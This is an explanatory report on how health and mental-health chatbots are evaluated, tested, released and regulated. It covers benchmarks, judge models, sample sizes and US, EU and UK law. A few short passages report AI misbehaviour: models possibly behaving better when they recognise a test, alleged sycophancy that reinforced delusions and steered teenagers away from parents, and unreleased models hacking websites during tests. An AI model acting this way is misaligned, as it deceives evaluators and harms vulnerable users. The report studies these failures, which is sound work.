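Aftab's questions about information that is missing, unwanted, late or wrong can help to find some of these hazards:

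| Problem | Example | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The calls stop and nobody explains why | State the last date in the first call and repeat it |
| Unwanted | The voice says that it missed him | Forbid claims to have feelings |
| Late | He learns during the last call that there will be no more | Offer a call from a person before the end |
| Wrong | He asks whether he is talking to a nurse, and the voice says yes | Require a truthful answer, and test it with people who have memory problems |

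Dependence is harder to find this way, because a person can gradually stop calling his sister even when every message from the system is correct and on time. The analyst has to look at weeks of use and at features that are working as the developer intended, such as warmth and memory.

Grading severity is the bigger problem. The NHS definition of harm includes psychological trauma and damage to well-being, but the NHS grades that Aftab describes depend mainly on how much treatment someone needs and whether the injury lasts. They suit a fracture better than two months of grief for a discontinued AI companion. The questionnaires described earlier can measure dependence, but there is no agreed score at which attachment becomes harm.

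Without an agreed scale for severity, a company can largely decide whether the risk of dependence is acceptable by how it rates the severity, before collecting any evidence. On the NHS risk matrix that Aftab used, a hazard with a high likelihood is acceptable if its severity is "minor" and the cost of reducing it further outweighs the benefit. If its severity is "major", the developer must eliminate or control it.

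A provisional scale could grade distress by how far it disrupts sleep, eating and contact with other people, how long it lasts, and whether the person needs help to recover. Older people and their families should help to set the grades, since they may judge the loss of a companion very differently from how an engineer would. Until there is some agreement on the grades, developers would do better to describe emotional harms separately, with the number of people affected, than to multiply made-up scores. A slight increase in loneliness among a million users would score very low on a matrix designed for individual incidents, yet it could matter more than a few severe cases.

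### Objections to safety cases

People who write a safety case usually want to launch the product, so they may look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. This happened with the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the team writing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the dangers that the exercise should have revealed.

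Feakins and colleagues call such documents "paper safety". They report a related objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence because arguing for a conclusion distorts their thinking. They reply that work on a proper safety case begins early in development and includes collecting evidence about risk until the system is retired. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of the decisions engineers made while designing it, not simply because it didn't crash in tests. They criticise much current work on safety cases for advanced AI because it concentrates on the decision to release a finished model.

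This is a good account of how to write safety cases, but it does not show that companies will write them that way. It also comes from advocates of the method, and one of them, Ibrahim Habli, supervised Aftab's thesis. An independent reviewer with the power to delay a launch would be a stronger safeguard, especially if the developer had to publish the claims it could not support.

Another objection is that the model may change after the developer has finished the argument. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) points out that a provider's update can alter a product's behaviour even when nobody has changed the product's own code. Similarly, the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa changed after its trial, so the trial evidence no longer fully covered it.

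Developers can reduce this problem by keeping the same model version where the provider allows it, rerunning the tests after every change and stating in the safety case which changes invalidate it. Aftab also divides his argument into modules, so that a new speech recogniser requires new evidence only for the parts it affects. That works less well for an LLM, because one model may interpret the patient's words, choose the next question and write the reply. Replacing it could affect almost every claim in the diagram.

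General-purpose chatbots are the hardest case because the method begins by defining a use, and they have no single use. Zhou recommends that a product refuse or redirect requests outside its declared scope. A hospital's telephone service can do this when a patient asks for investment advice, but ChatGPT's scope includes nearly everything people ask about. Feakins and colleagues instead start from specific dangerous events, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and ask how the developer has controlled each one. A company could do the same for dangerous events in care, such as a chatbot falsely reassuring someone who is having a stroke.

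That would produce limited arguments, none of which would cover the uses nobody thought of. But many important uses are well known. OpenAI can count the people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each week, so it could begin with those who ask whether they need to go to hospital.

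## Which tests find these failures before users do?

A safety case needs evidence that the system behaves as its developer claims, and developers must gather much of that evidence before release. They have six main ways to do so.

| Method | What goes in | What testers score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A complete case with answer options | The chosen answer | Whether a patient could describe the case or use the answer |
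| Rubric-graded replies | A written conversation that stops at the user's last message | One reply, against a checklist | How the user reacts to the reply |
| Scripted crises | A fixed series of increasingly serious messages | Whether the replies recognise danger and offer help | Users who change course because of a reply |
| Simulated users | A character for an LLM to play | The whole conversation | Things people do that LLMs don't imitate |
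| Human volunteers | People acting out a case | What they decide to do | Real illness and fear, and rare harms |
| Supervised use | Patients' real problems, with a clinician watching | Errors, interventions and outcomes | How the system does without the clinician, and rare harms |

The first four tests are cheap enough to repeat after every update, but a good result on a cheap test may not hold with real users. In the Oxford trial, exam scores and simulated patients both predicted poorly how real participants would do. The answer format can also change a failure rate, as it did with the ChatGPT Health vignettes.

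### HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025, and several AI companies now report their scores on it. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, most of which a model generated. The tested model replies to the last message in each conversation, and a second model decides which criteria the reply meets. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026), and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

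Suppose, with invented criteria, that a user describes the signs of a stroke:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 10 |
| Explains the possible causes | 7 |
| Asks about medicines | 5 |
| Uses plain language | 4 |

A reply that does everything except mention the ambulance earns 16 of 26 points (62%), although following it could be fatal. Developers should therefore also report HealthBench Consensus, a subset with 34 criteria for critical behaviours such as emergency referral, according to *Medmarks* (2026). The two scores can give quite different impressions. OpenAI reported that the full score rose from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 67.2% for GPT-5's reasoning version, while the Consensus score rose only from 88.7% to 95.7%.

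An average score can also hide poor performance in one specialty. For *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) picked out the 610 conversations about mental health and tested 20 models on them. The top five, led by Kimi K2.6 at 62.7%, were statistically tied. In three leading model families, the newest model scored 1.4 to 5.9 points below its predecessor. Only 19 of the 610 conversations were mainly about suicide or self-harm, so even a high score is weak evidence that a model handles crises well.

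HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench, has 525 tasks based on clinicians' real conversations with chatbots. Physicians' answers scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). OpenAI built the test and scored its own products on it.

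Small leads on this test mean little. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report in *MDIA* that their company's system beat OpenAI's clinical product by 3.7 points, but changing the grading model moved their system's score by about three points. In an earlier version, supplying the whole conversation instead of only the last message moved it by five or six.

### MATRIX, step by step

*MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) tests systems that take a patient's history. It starts with a hazard analysis, much as Aftab did, rather than a collection of questions.

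1. AI developers, a clinician and a safety specialist listed 17 kinds of patient behaviour, such as disputing a summary, making small talk or mentioning an unrelated emergency. They then set out 28 ways the system should behave and 40 hazardous scenarios in which it doesn't.
2. An LLM called PatBot plays a patient who behaves in one of these ways.
3. Another LLM, BehvJudge, reads the conversation and passes or fails it, with reasons.

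Before using the judge, the team tested it on 240 invented dialogues. Eighty were safe, and another LLM had written hazards into the other 160. Ten clinicians each labelled 24 of the dialogues for comparison.

| Measure | Meaning | Judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of hazardous dialogues flagged | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | Share of safe dialogues passed | 0.84 | 0.84 |
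| Precision | Share of flagged dialogues that were hazardous | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| F1 | Precision and sensitivity combined | 0.96 | 0.94 |

F1 is 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity), so it is high only when both are high. The judge flagged almost every hazardous dialogue but also wrongly flagged about 13 of the 80 safe ones.

The judge's F1 of 0.96 depends on two-thirds of the dialogues being hazardous. If only 100 of 10,000 real conversations were hazardous, the judge would catch all or nearly all of them and wrongly flag about 1,600 others. Its precision would fall to 6% and its F1 to 0.11. The inserted hazards may also have been easier to spot than failures that occur naturally.

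The main experiment tested five models on 14 hazard scenarios in each of ten clinical areas, three times each, for 420 dialogues per model and 2,100 in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 69%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, GPT-4o 61%, Llama 3 70B 47% and Llama 3 8B 20%. Developers have since replaced all five models, but the pattern of results is still useful. On average, the models correctly handled only 18% of emergencies within the scope of the call and 33% of those outside it.

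The judge sometimes fails safe conversations, which makes these figures too low. If it wrongly failed 16% of safe conversations here too, Gemini's true pass rate would be about 82%. The same correction raises the pass rate for emergencies within scope only from 18% to 21%, so the judge's false alarms can't explain why it is so low.

### VERA-MH

Spring Health, a US mental health company, developed VERA-MH, an open test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. The current version has three steps (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026, *VERA-MH*).

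First, an LLM plays 100 characters that clinicians have checked. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. Each character has two conversations with the chatbot, each up to 30 turns long.

Next, a judge model answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes-or-no. They cover five areas: whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of an AI. In each area, the judge checks for the most serious failings first and stops when it finds one. That failing determines whether the chatbot is rated "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal" in that area. If the judge finds none, the rating is "best practice".

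Finally, the software reports the share of conversations that received each rating in each area. Chatbots are harder to rank this way than with a single score, but developers can see which question a chatbot failed. Testing one company's model costs about $220.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers checked an earlier version with ten characters. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority view, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge rated half the conversations as having high potential for harm because the chatbot had not established whether the user was suicidal or in danger.

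The judge was worse at detecting potential harm than the overall agreement suggests. Depending on the model used, it caught only 77% to 85% of the ratings that clinicians considered potentially harmful. A developer who read only the flagged conversations would miss about one in five serious failures.

### K-Bench

Of the 2026 mental health tests described here, K-Bench has the broadest coverage, and a stronger check of its judge than most. Vowels and colleagues started from accounts by people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse. They varied up to 122 details, including how readily the patient discloses things. Six clinicians rated 151 transcripts to calibrate the judge.

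The team also compared the simulated patients' language with 50 real conversations between people and a voice chatbot called Amanda, and found substantial overlap. But the studies that supplied those conversations did not let people at risk continue, so the comparison covers only patients without any risk and cannot show that the simulated suicidal patients are realistic.

Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's cases and judging instructions secret so that developers cannot train a model to pass, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. Belli and colleagues published theirs for VERA-MH, and accept that developers could tune a model to its characters. An independent body with access to the secret cases could reduce both problems. This would be especially useful for K-Bench, because Kivira Health paid for part of the work and its chief technology officer co-led the study.

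High scores on K-Bench do not mean that chatbots can now do therapy, because K-Bench concentrates on recognising and exploring risk. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) measures the quality of therapy in simulated conversations. All 12 models it tested averaged below 4 out of 6, although they were older than the models tested on K-Bench.

### Patients who explain too well

A simulated patient has the whole case in its instructions and is usually articulate. Early VERA-MH characters wrote several polished paragraphs, thanked the chatbot profusely and described their state of mind between asterisks. Belli and colleagues have since made the characters' messages shorter and instructed them to leave if the conversation stops being useful.

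It is harder to make the characters hold back. In Bentley and colleagues' study, only 36.5% of clinicians' ratings agreed with how open the character was scripted to be. Some characters meant to hint at suicidal thoughts may have stated them plainly, which would make the test too easy.

Simulated patients also need to do more than seem realistic. Lim and colleagues showed 13 members of the public four pairs of transcripts, each with one simulated patient and one real one. Most people judged the simulated conversation more realistic in three of the four pairs. Some thought short answers were realistic, while others expected patients to be imprecise. Developers could instead measure how often real patients leave out particular details and program simulated patients to do the same.

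### Who checks the judge?

In MATRIX, Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and the highest-scoring system. In K-Bench, GPT-4o plays the patient and grades the conversation. A model that does not recognise "I've sorted out my paperwork" as a possible sign of suicidal planning may miss it both when chatting and when judging.

Using judges from several companies helps reveal favouritism. Flathers and colleagues used three, which ranked the 20 models almost identically. The judges at first seemed to score their own companies' models differently from the rest, though not always higher. This difference almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for each judge's overall strictness. But all three judges can still miss the same failures, so clinicians also need to read a random sample of the conversations that every judge passed.

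Clinicians' judgments are an imperfect standard too. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians' most common disagreement was between the two extreme ratings, "best practice" and "high potential for harm". In the study by Vowels and colleagues, clinicians agreed on 89.4% of items overall but on only 65.7% of ratings of suicide risk severity.

The judge's 94.2% match with the clinicians' consensus, mentioned earlier, makes it look more consistent than the clinicians partly because a consensus removes some individual mistakes. Suppose three clinicians each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two will agree 82% of the time, but a fourth, equally accurate clinician will match the majority 88% of the time. When Bentley and colleagues made a fairer comparison by treating the judge as one more rater, agreement barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.76.

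HealthBench's physicians also disagreed with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that a model grader matched individual physicians' judgements slightly better than other physicians did (0.698 against 0.672, where 1 is perfect). This supports trusting the grader about as much as one physician, which may not be enough to decide whether to release a product.

### Recognising a test, and months of use

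A model may behave better when its input looks like a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider such results alongside evidence that the model can tell when it is being tested. For example, a simulated suicidal user who writes in perfect paragraphs could reveal the test to the model. Developers can check for this effect by replaying real conversations, with users' consent, and comparing the model's replies with those it gives to simulated patients.

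The test also has to use the settings people get. According to its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, OpenAI runs its mental health tests at the lowest reasoning setting because that setting accounts for the vast majority of use.

None of these benchmarks covers months of use. HealthBench scores one reply, and VERA-MH and K-Bench start each conversation with no history from earlier ones. The audit of 810 simulated conversations stopped at ten turns. A developer could simulate 60 daily conversations with the product's memory switched on, then check whether the product still encourages the user to see friends. That might reveal that a companion's replies become more possessive over time, but only a study of people can show whether they become dependent on the companion.

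### How many clean conversations are enough?

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of conversations. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, since a higher failure rate would probably have shown itself. For small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*n*:

| Conversations without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
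|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

AMIE had no safety stops in 100 conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. A single failure in *n* conversations raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, so a developer who sees one needs roughly 4,700 conversations to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, compared with 3,000 if there are no failures.

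The conversations also have to be independent. Running 100 characters 30 times each gives 3,000 conversations, but if a failure depends entirely on the character, they provide only as much evidence as 100. If the judge catches 80% of failures, 3,000 conversations that it passes support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 800, rather than 1 in 1,000.

Rare emergencies are a bigger problem because a test using ordinary calls will include few of them. In the hospital telephone service described earlier, 0.5% of calls involved an emergency, so a trial of 3,000 ordinary calls would include about 15. Even if the software caught all 15, its true miss rate for emergencies could still be as high as 18%. Developers therefore need a separate test of emergencies only, covering a range of symptoms and ways of describing them.

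### A staged release

A developer can limit the damage from failures that tests miss if it exposes more people to the system only as the evidence grows. For the telephone service, the stages might look like this, with illustrative thresholds. A hospital should set its own thresholds before it sees any results.

| Stage | Who takes part | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Simulated patients and recorded calls | It detects at least 95% of several hundred varied emergencies | It gives treatment advice or says it is human |
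| Volunteers | People over 70 acting out cases, some with hearing loss | They choose the right care as often as after a nurse's call | They often misunderstand the advice |
| Live supervision | 300 patients, with a nurse listening to every call | The nurse never has to prevent serious harm | The nurse has to do so once |
| Limited release | 3,000 patients, with a nurse reviewing every call the same day | No patient comes to serious harm because of the service | One does, or the nurse's reviews fall behind |
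| Wider use | More hospitals, added one at a time | Missed emergencies stay within the agreed limit | They exceed it, or an update invalidates the tests |

The 300 supervised calls can show whether patients hear the questions, get upset or hang up, but they would include only one or two emergencies, too few to confirm the 95% detection rate. Volunteers are less suitable for testing a crisis chatbot, since Belli and colleagues point out that asking people to pretend to be suicidal raises ethical questions. Willing clinicians could play those parts.

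Stopping after one serious failure makes sense while few people are using the service. By the earlier calculation, a service taking 10,000 calls a month would miss an average of one emergency a month even when everything worked as planned, so the same rule would stop it most months. Suppose the hospital instead investigates every missed emergency and pauses the service if there are four in a month. A service that misses one a month on average would trigger a pause by chance in about 2% of months. If patients understated their symptoms and the average rose to four, the chance of a pause would be 57% each month, and at an average of eight it would be 96%.

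The hospital should pause sooner if an investigation finds a fault likely to recur, such as a new speech recogniser that drops the word "can't". It also has to find the emergencies that both the software and the nurse missed during the call, so staff would have to check which cleared patients later came back to hospital or died.

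## Who is responsible once the system is in use?

The hospital in the last example would have to answer for a missed emergency, and the maker of its telephone software would probably have to report it to a regulator. If the same patient had typed her symptoms into ChatGPT and got the same bad advice, in most countries nobody would have had to report it to a health regulator. The difference comes mainly from what each company said its product was for.

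### One app, three descriptions

Under US law, software is normally a medical device if the company intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Since 2016 the law has excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA's guidance *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, gives examples of claims that fit this exclusion and claims that do not.

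Suppose a company builds an app in which an LLM talks to people about their worries at bedtime, teaches breathing exercises and keeps a sleep diary. The company could describe it in three ways:

| Description | Likely status in the US |
|---|---|
| Helps you relax and manage stress | Wellness product, if the risk is low |
| Tracks your sleep which, with other healthy habits, may help you live well with anxiety | Wellness product, if the risk is low |
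| Helps treat your anxiety disorder | Medical device |

The model and its replies could be identical in all three cases. With the third description, the company would normally need the FDA's permission to sell the app and would have to report deaths and serious injuries linked to it. With the first two, the FDA does not intend to check whether a low-risk app is a device. The agency warns that this policy does not mean such an app has been shown to be safe or effective.

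The company's advertising has to match the product's stated purpose and the product has to be low-risk, so wording alone isn't enough. But the FDA's examples of riskier products include sunlamps, implants and lasers, which don't help much in deciding whether months of conversation with a depressed user are low-risk. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the guidance does not specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. The agency also issued the guidance without asking for public comment.

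General-purpose chatbots mostly stay outside medical device law because a product's legal status usually depends more on the company's stated purpose than on how customers use it. OpenAI says its health features are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, yet many people use chatbots to diagnose symptoms.

Software for doctors can be exempt from device law if clinicians can independently review and understand its recommendations, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that in January the FDA also relaxed its enforcement for some software that gives clinicians a single diagnosis or treatment. The law therefore protects a doctor's ability to check the advice, but not that of a patient who asks a general-purpose chatbot the same question.

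### The FDA's meeting on AI therapists

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI devices for mental health. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The chair, Ami Bhatt, opened the meeting by saying it would not focus on broadly available AI tools, which are the ones most people use.

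According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee discussed a hypothetical prescription app for adults with major depression who had refused therapy. Members thought it could bring help sooner, especially in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, partly to rule out physical causes, and to agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse. They also suggested a one-tap button for reaching further support. They doubted that a waiting list was the right comparison for trials of such apps. Comparison with a waiting list was also the main weakness of the Therabot trial.

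FDA staff then asked about selling the app without a prescription and letting it diagnose people who had never seen a clinician. Members were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms this way than with treating moderate or severe depression. They wanted long, high-quality trials run by independent investigators. For children, they thought developers should design a separate version for each age group.

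The committee can only advise, and its advice concerned products whose developers declare a medical purpose. A developer that wants to avoid long trials can still describe its app as stress relief.

### Europe and the UK

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies also depends on the purpose the maker gives in its labels, instructions and promotional material. If a company intends its software to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an independent body normally has to assess it before sale, and the requirements increase with the harm a wrong decision could cause.

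The EU's AI Act adds duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for AI devices that need this independent assessment. These duties were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

Other parts of the Act apply to general-purpose chatbots. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. The Act also prohibits AI that exploits a person's age or disability in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The companion chatbot "Big sis Billie" invited a man with impaired thinking to visit "her" apartment, and a similar case would be a serious test of that rule.

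In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said in 2023 that a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims. Adapting the same model for a medical purpose probably makes it one. Under the MHRA's 2025 guidance on digital mental health products, regulation depends on how much the software does as well as its purpose, so an app that works out a treatment is regulated, while a simple mood diary may not be. In September 2025, the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

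### What the states require

Some US states have written rules for chatbots that are not medical devices. The table compares three of these laws.

| | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Therapy offered to the public | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs | Systems that simulate a continuing relationship |
| Main requirements | A licensed professional must conduct the therapy | Disclosure where users could mistake the chatbot for a person, a crisis protocol and extra protection for minors | Regular disclosure and a crisis protocol |
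| Who can act | State regulator | Injured users | Attorney general |
| Money at stake | Up to $10,000 per violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, lets therapists use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and keeping notes. If AI helps with a recorded session, the client must agree in writing. Therapists may not let AI detect a client's emotions or communicate with the client therapeutically, which includes offering empathy in response to distress. An Illinois psychologist who gave her clients an app like Therabot could therefore break the law even if she read every message.

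The Illinois law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A general-purpose chatbot might be exempt for that reason, although it can have much the same conversation as a therapy chatbot with far less supervision. The law therefore has part of the same problem as device law, because the strictest rule applies to whoever openly offers therapy.

California and New York define companion chatbots by their features, such as keeping up a relationship over repeated conversations, so a company can't avoid these laws just by calling its product entertainment. California's definition may cover ChatGPT, since many people use it for companionship.

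California's SB 243 requires operators to adopt and publish procedures for preventing content about suicide or self-harm and for directing users to crisis services (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). A helpline message may be enough to meet the crisis-service requirement, though Ajmani and colleagues' survey suggests that such a message often achieves little.

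Lawmakers also weakened the bill before passing it. They replaced independent audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games, and the bill lost some supporters as a result, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Operators must start sending annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention in July 2027 (California Legislature's *CA SB243*). The office will publish data from these reports (Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025). The data could show how operators handle suicidal users, but not what happened to those users afterwards.

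There is little evidence yet of how any of these laws affect people. The Illinois regulator can investigate any suspected violation (IDFPR, 2025), but it depends on complaints from the public, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. One definite effect, described in the same report, is that the therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois. Nobody knows how many of them found a therapist, turned to ChatGPT or went without help.

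### The states' suits against OpenAI

Governments can also act under ordinary consumer protection law, which does not depend on whether a chatbot is a device or a companion. Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI.

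On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT at times discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

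OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also told Levy that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or productivity. These figures describe typical teenagers, not the unusual ones the lawsuits are mainly about.

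*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains why the states sued under consumer law. Their suits may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product, which could be easier to establish than whether ChatGPT caused a particular death, one of the disputed questions in the Raine case. In a similar case in New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. A judge later added $567 million. OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's replies are constitutionally protected speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis.

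Consumer law can apply to chatbots that medical device law does not cover. A company can avoid device rules by not claiming that its chatbot treats anyone, but if it tells the public that the chatbot is safe, it may have to defend that statement in court. A company that made no promises about safety would be harder to sue for deception.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states are seeking penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. Some demands go well beyond care, such as a limit on AI models that improve themselves. The courts have not ruled on the allegations.

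More states may follow. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Replika to demand stronger safeguards and testing (ConsumerAffairs, *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). A large group of states is now investigating ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users, including older people (ConsumerAffairs, *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*). OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it takes the concerns seriously and will respond constructively.

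### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has opened two separate inquiries. In one, it ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the developer of Character.AI in September 2025 to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' engagement. Character.AI said it looked forward to working with the agency, while Meta declined to comment.

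This inquiry is a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, according to the FTC (2025). Such studies often take years to produce a public report, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Companies could replace their models several times before then.

The second inquiry could lead to litigation. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that on 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The inquiry followed incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites during tests, so health conversations are at most one part of it. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Press reports at the time included no statement from Anthropic.

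### Why most harms go unreported

US device makers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their product may have caused or contributed to. Drug companies have similar duties. If a user of the bedtime app died after following its advice, the company would have to report the death if it had sold the app as a treatment for anxiety. It probably wouldn't have to if it had sold the app as stress relief, because the FDA does not intend to enforce the reporting rules for low-risk wellness products.

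The EU is a partial exception, because its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to the EU's AI Office. But a provider can only report harm that it has learned about and connected to its model. Doctors and researchers may never see the reports, because they go to a regulator.

Elsewhere, most reports are voluntary. Reiter describes three main sources in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*. The Human Line Project publishes stories from the press and from people who contact it. The AI Incident Database is much larger but less carefully edited. Doctors also publish reports of individual cases in journals, and these are probably more accurate but rare. Many people who could report an incident have never heard of the Human Line Project or the AI Incident Database.

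These collections can reveal new kinds of harm, but they can't show which chatbot is safer. Suppose a database has 50 reports about one chatbot and 10 about another. If the first has ten times as many users, the second has twice as many reports per user. Users of the first may also be more likely to report problems if a newspaper has just written about it.

Often the hospital treating a patient hasn't seen the conversation with the AI, and the company that has it doesn't know the patient was harmed. Reiter wants governments to require companies to report safety problems and to make reporting easy for users. For a case like the bromide poisoning, doctors would also need a way to file a report, and the company would have to keep the conversation and record which model produced it.

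Any such rule needs a narrow trigger. OpenAI estimates that so many users are suicidal that a duty to report every conversation about suicide would overwhelm the regulator and expose many private messages. A more practical trigger would be a death, a suicide attempt or a hospital admission that a user, relative or clinician has linked to the chatbot.

Several speakers at the FDA meeting proposed giving outsiders more access. Leo Anthony Celi and a colleague from MIT wanted developers to provide an interface that would let researchers, clinicians and patients test a model at any time, using simulated people in a crisis. Others asked for shared testing facilities and a national registry of long-term outcomes. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, thought an understaffed FDA could hardly evaluate models that change after approval. Continuous testing would help with this, but it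 would not show what happened to real users, so a registry or linked health records would still be necessary.

Jialin Liu and Siru Liu combine these ideas in their framework for personal health systems, which includes reports of harm, regular public reporting by companies and independent safety evaluation. They acknowledge that the framework addresses some problems before there is much evidence about them.

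### Advice to users and clinicians

With few binding rules, professional bodies have mostly told people to be careful. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. Health Tech World's *AI chatbot risks top health tech hazard report* (2026) says ECRI based the ranking on surveys of its members, published research, device tests and investigations of incidents. The ranking is a judgement about priorities and does not mean that chatbots injure more people than any other technology. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's president, was worried that confident, helpful-sounding answers lead people to rely on chatbots uncritically, though he said the systems had not suddenly become dangerous.

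ECRI's staff think chatbots can help with background reading or explaining a complicated topic, but they say users should verify the information and consult an expert before acting on it. This is sensible advice for a hospital employee who can ask a colleague, but it is less useful to someone who asked a chatbot because no expert was available.

The American Psychological Association (APA) warned the public in November 2025 not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for a qualified professional. Vaile Wright, who represented the APA at the FDA meeting, told policymakers about a grey area in which people use products for mental health support that companies market for other purposes. She asked for stronger evidence before and after release, and for a public list of the digital tools that the FDA has cleared. Patients and doctors could use the list to check whether the FDA has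 cleared a particular app, which is hard to tell from its advertising.

### Would strict rules take help away?

Many people cannot get or afford care. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, told the FDA's committee that this unmet need is driving people towards generative AI, and that well-designed wellness products can help them at low risk. He thought the existing rules were enough. A ban can have drawbacks, since Ash's users in Illinois lost a service that some of them presumably found helpful.

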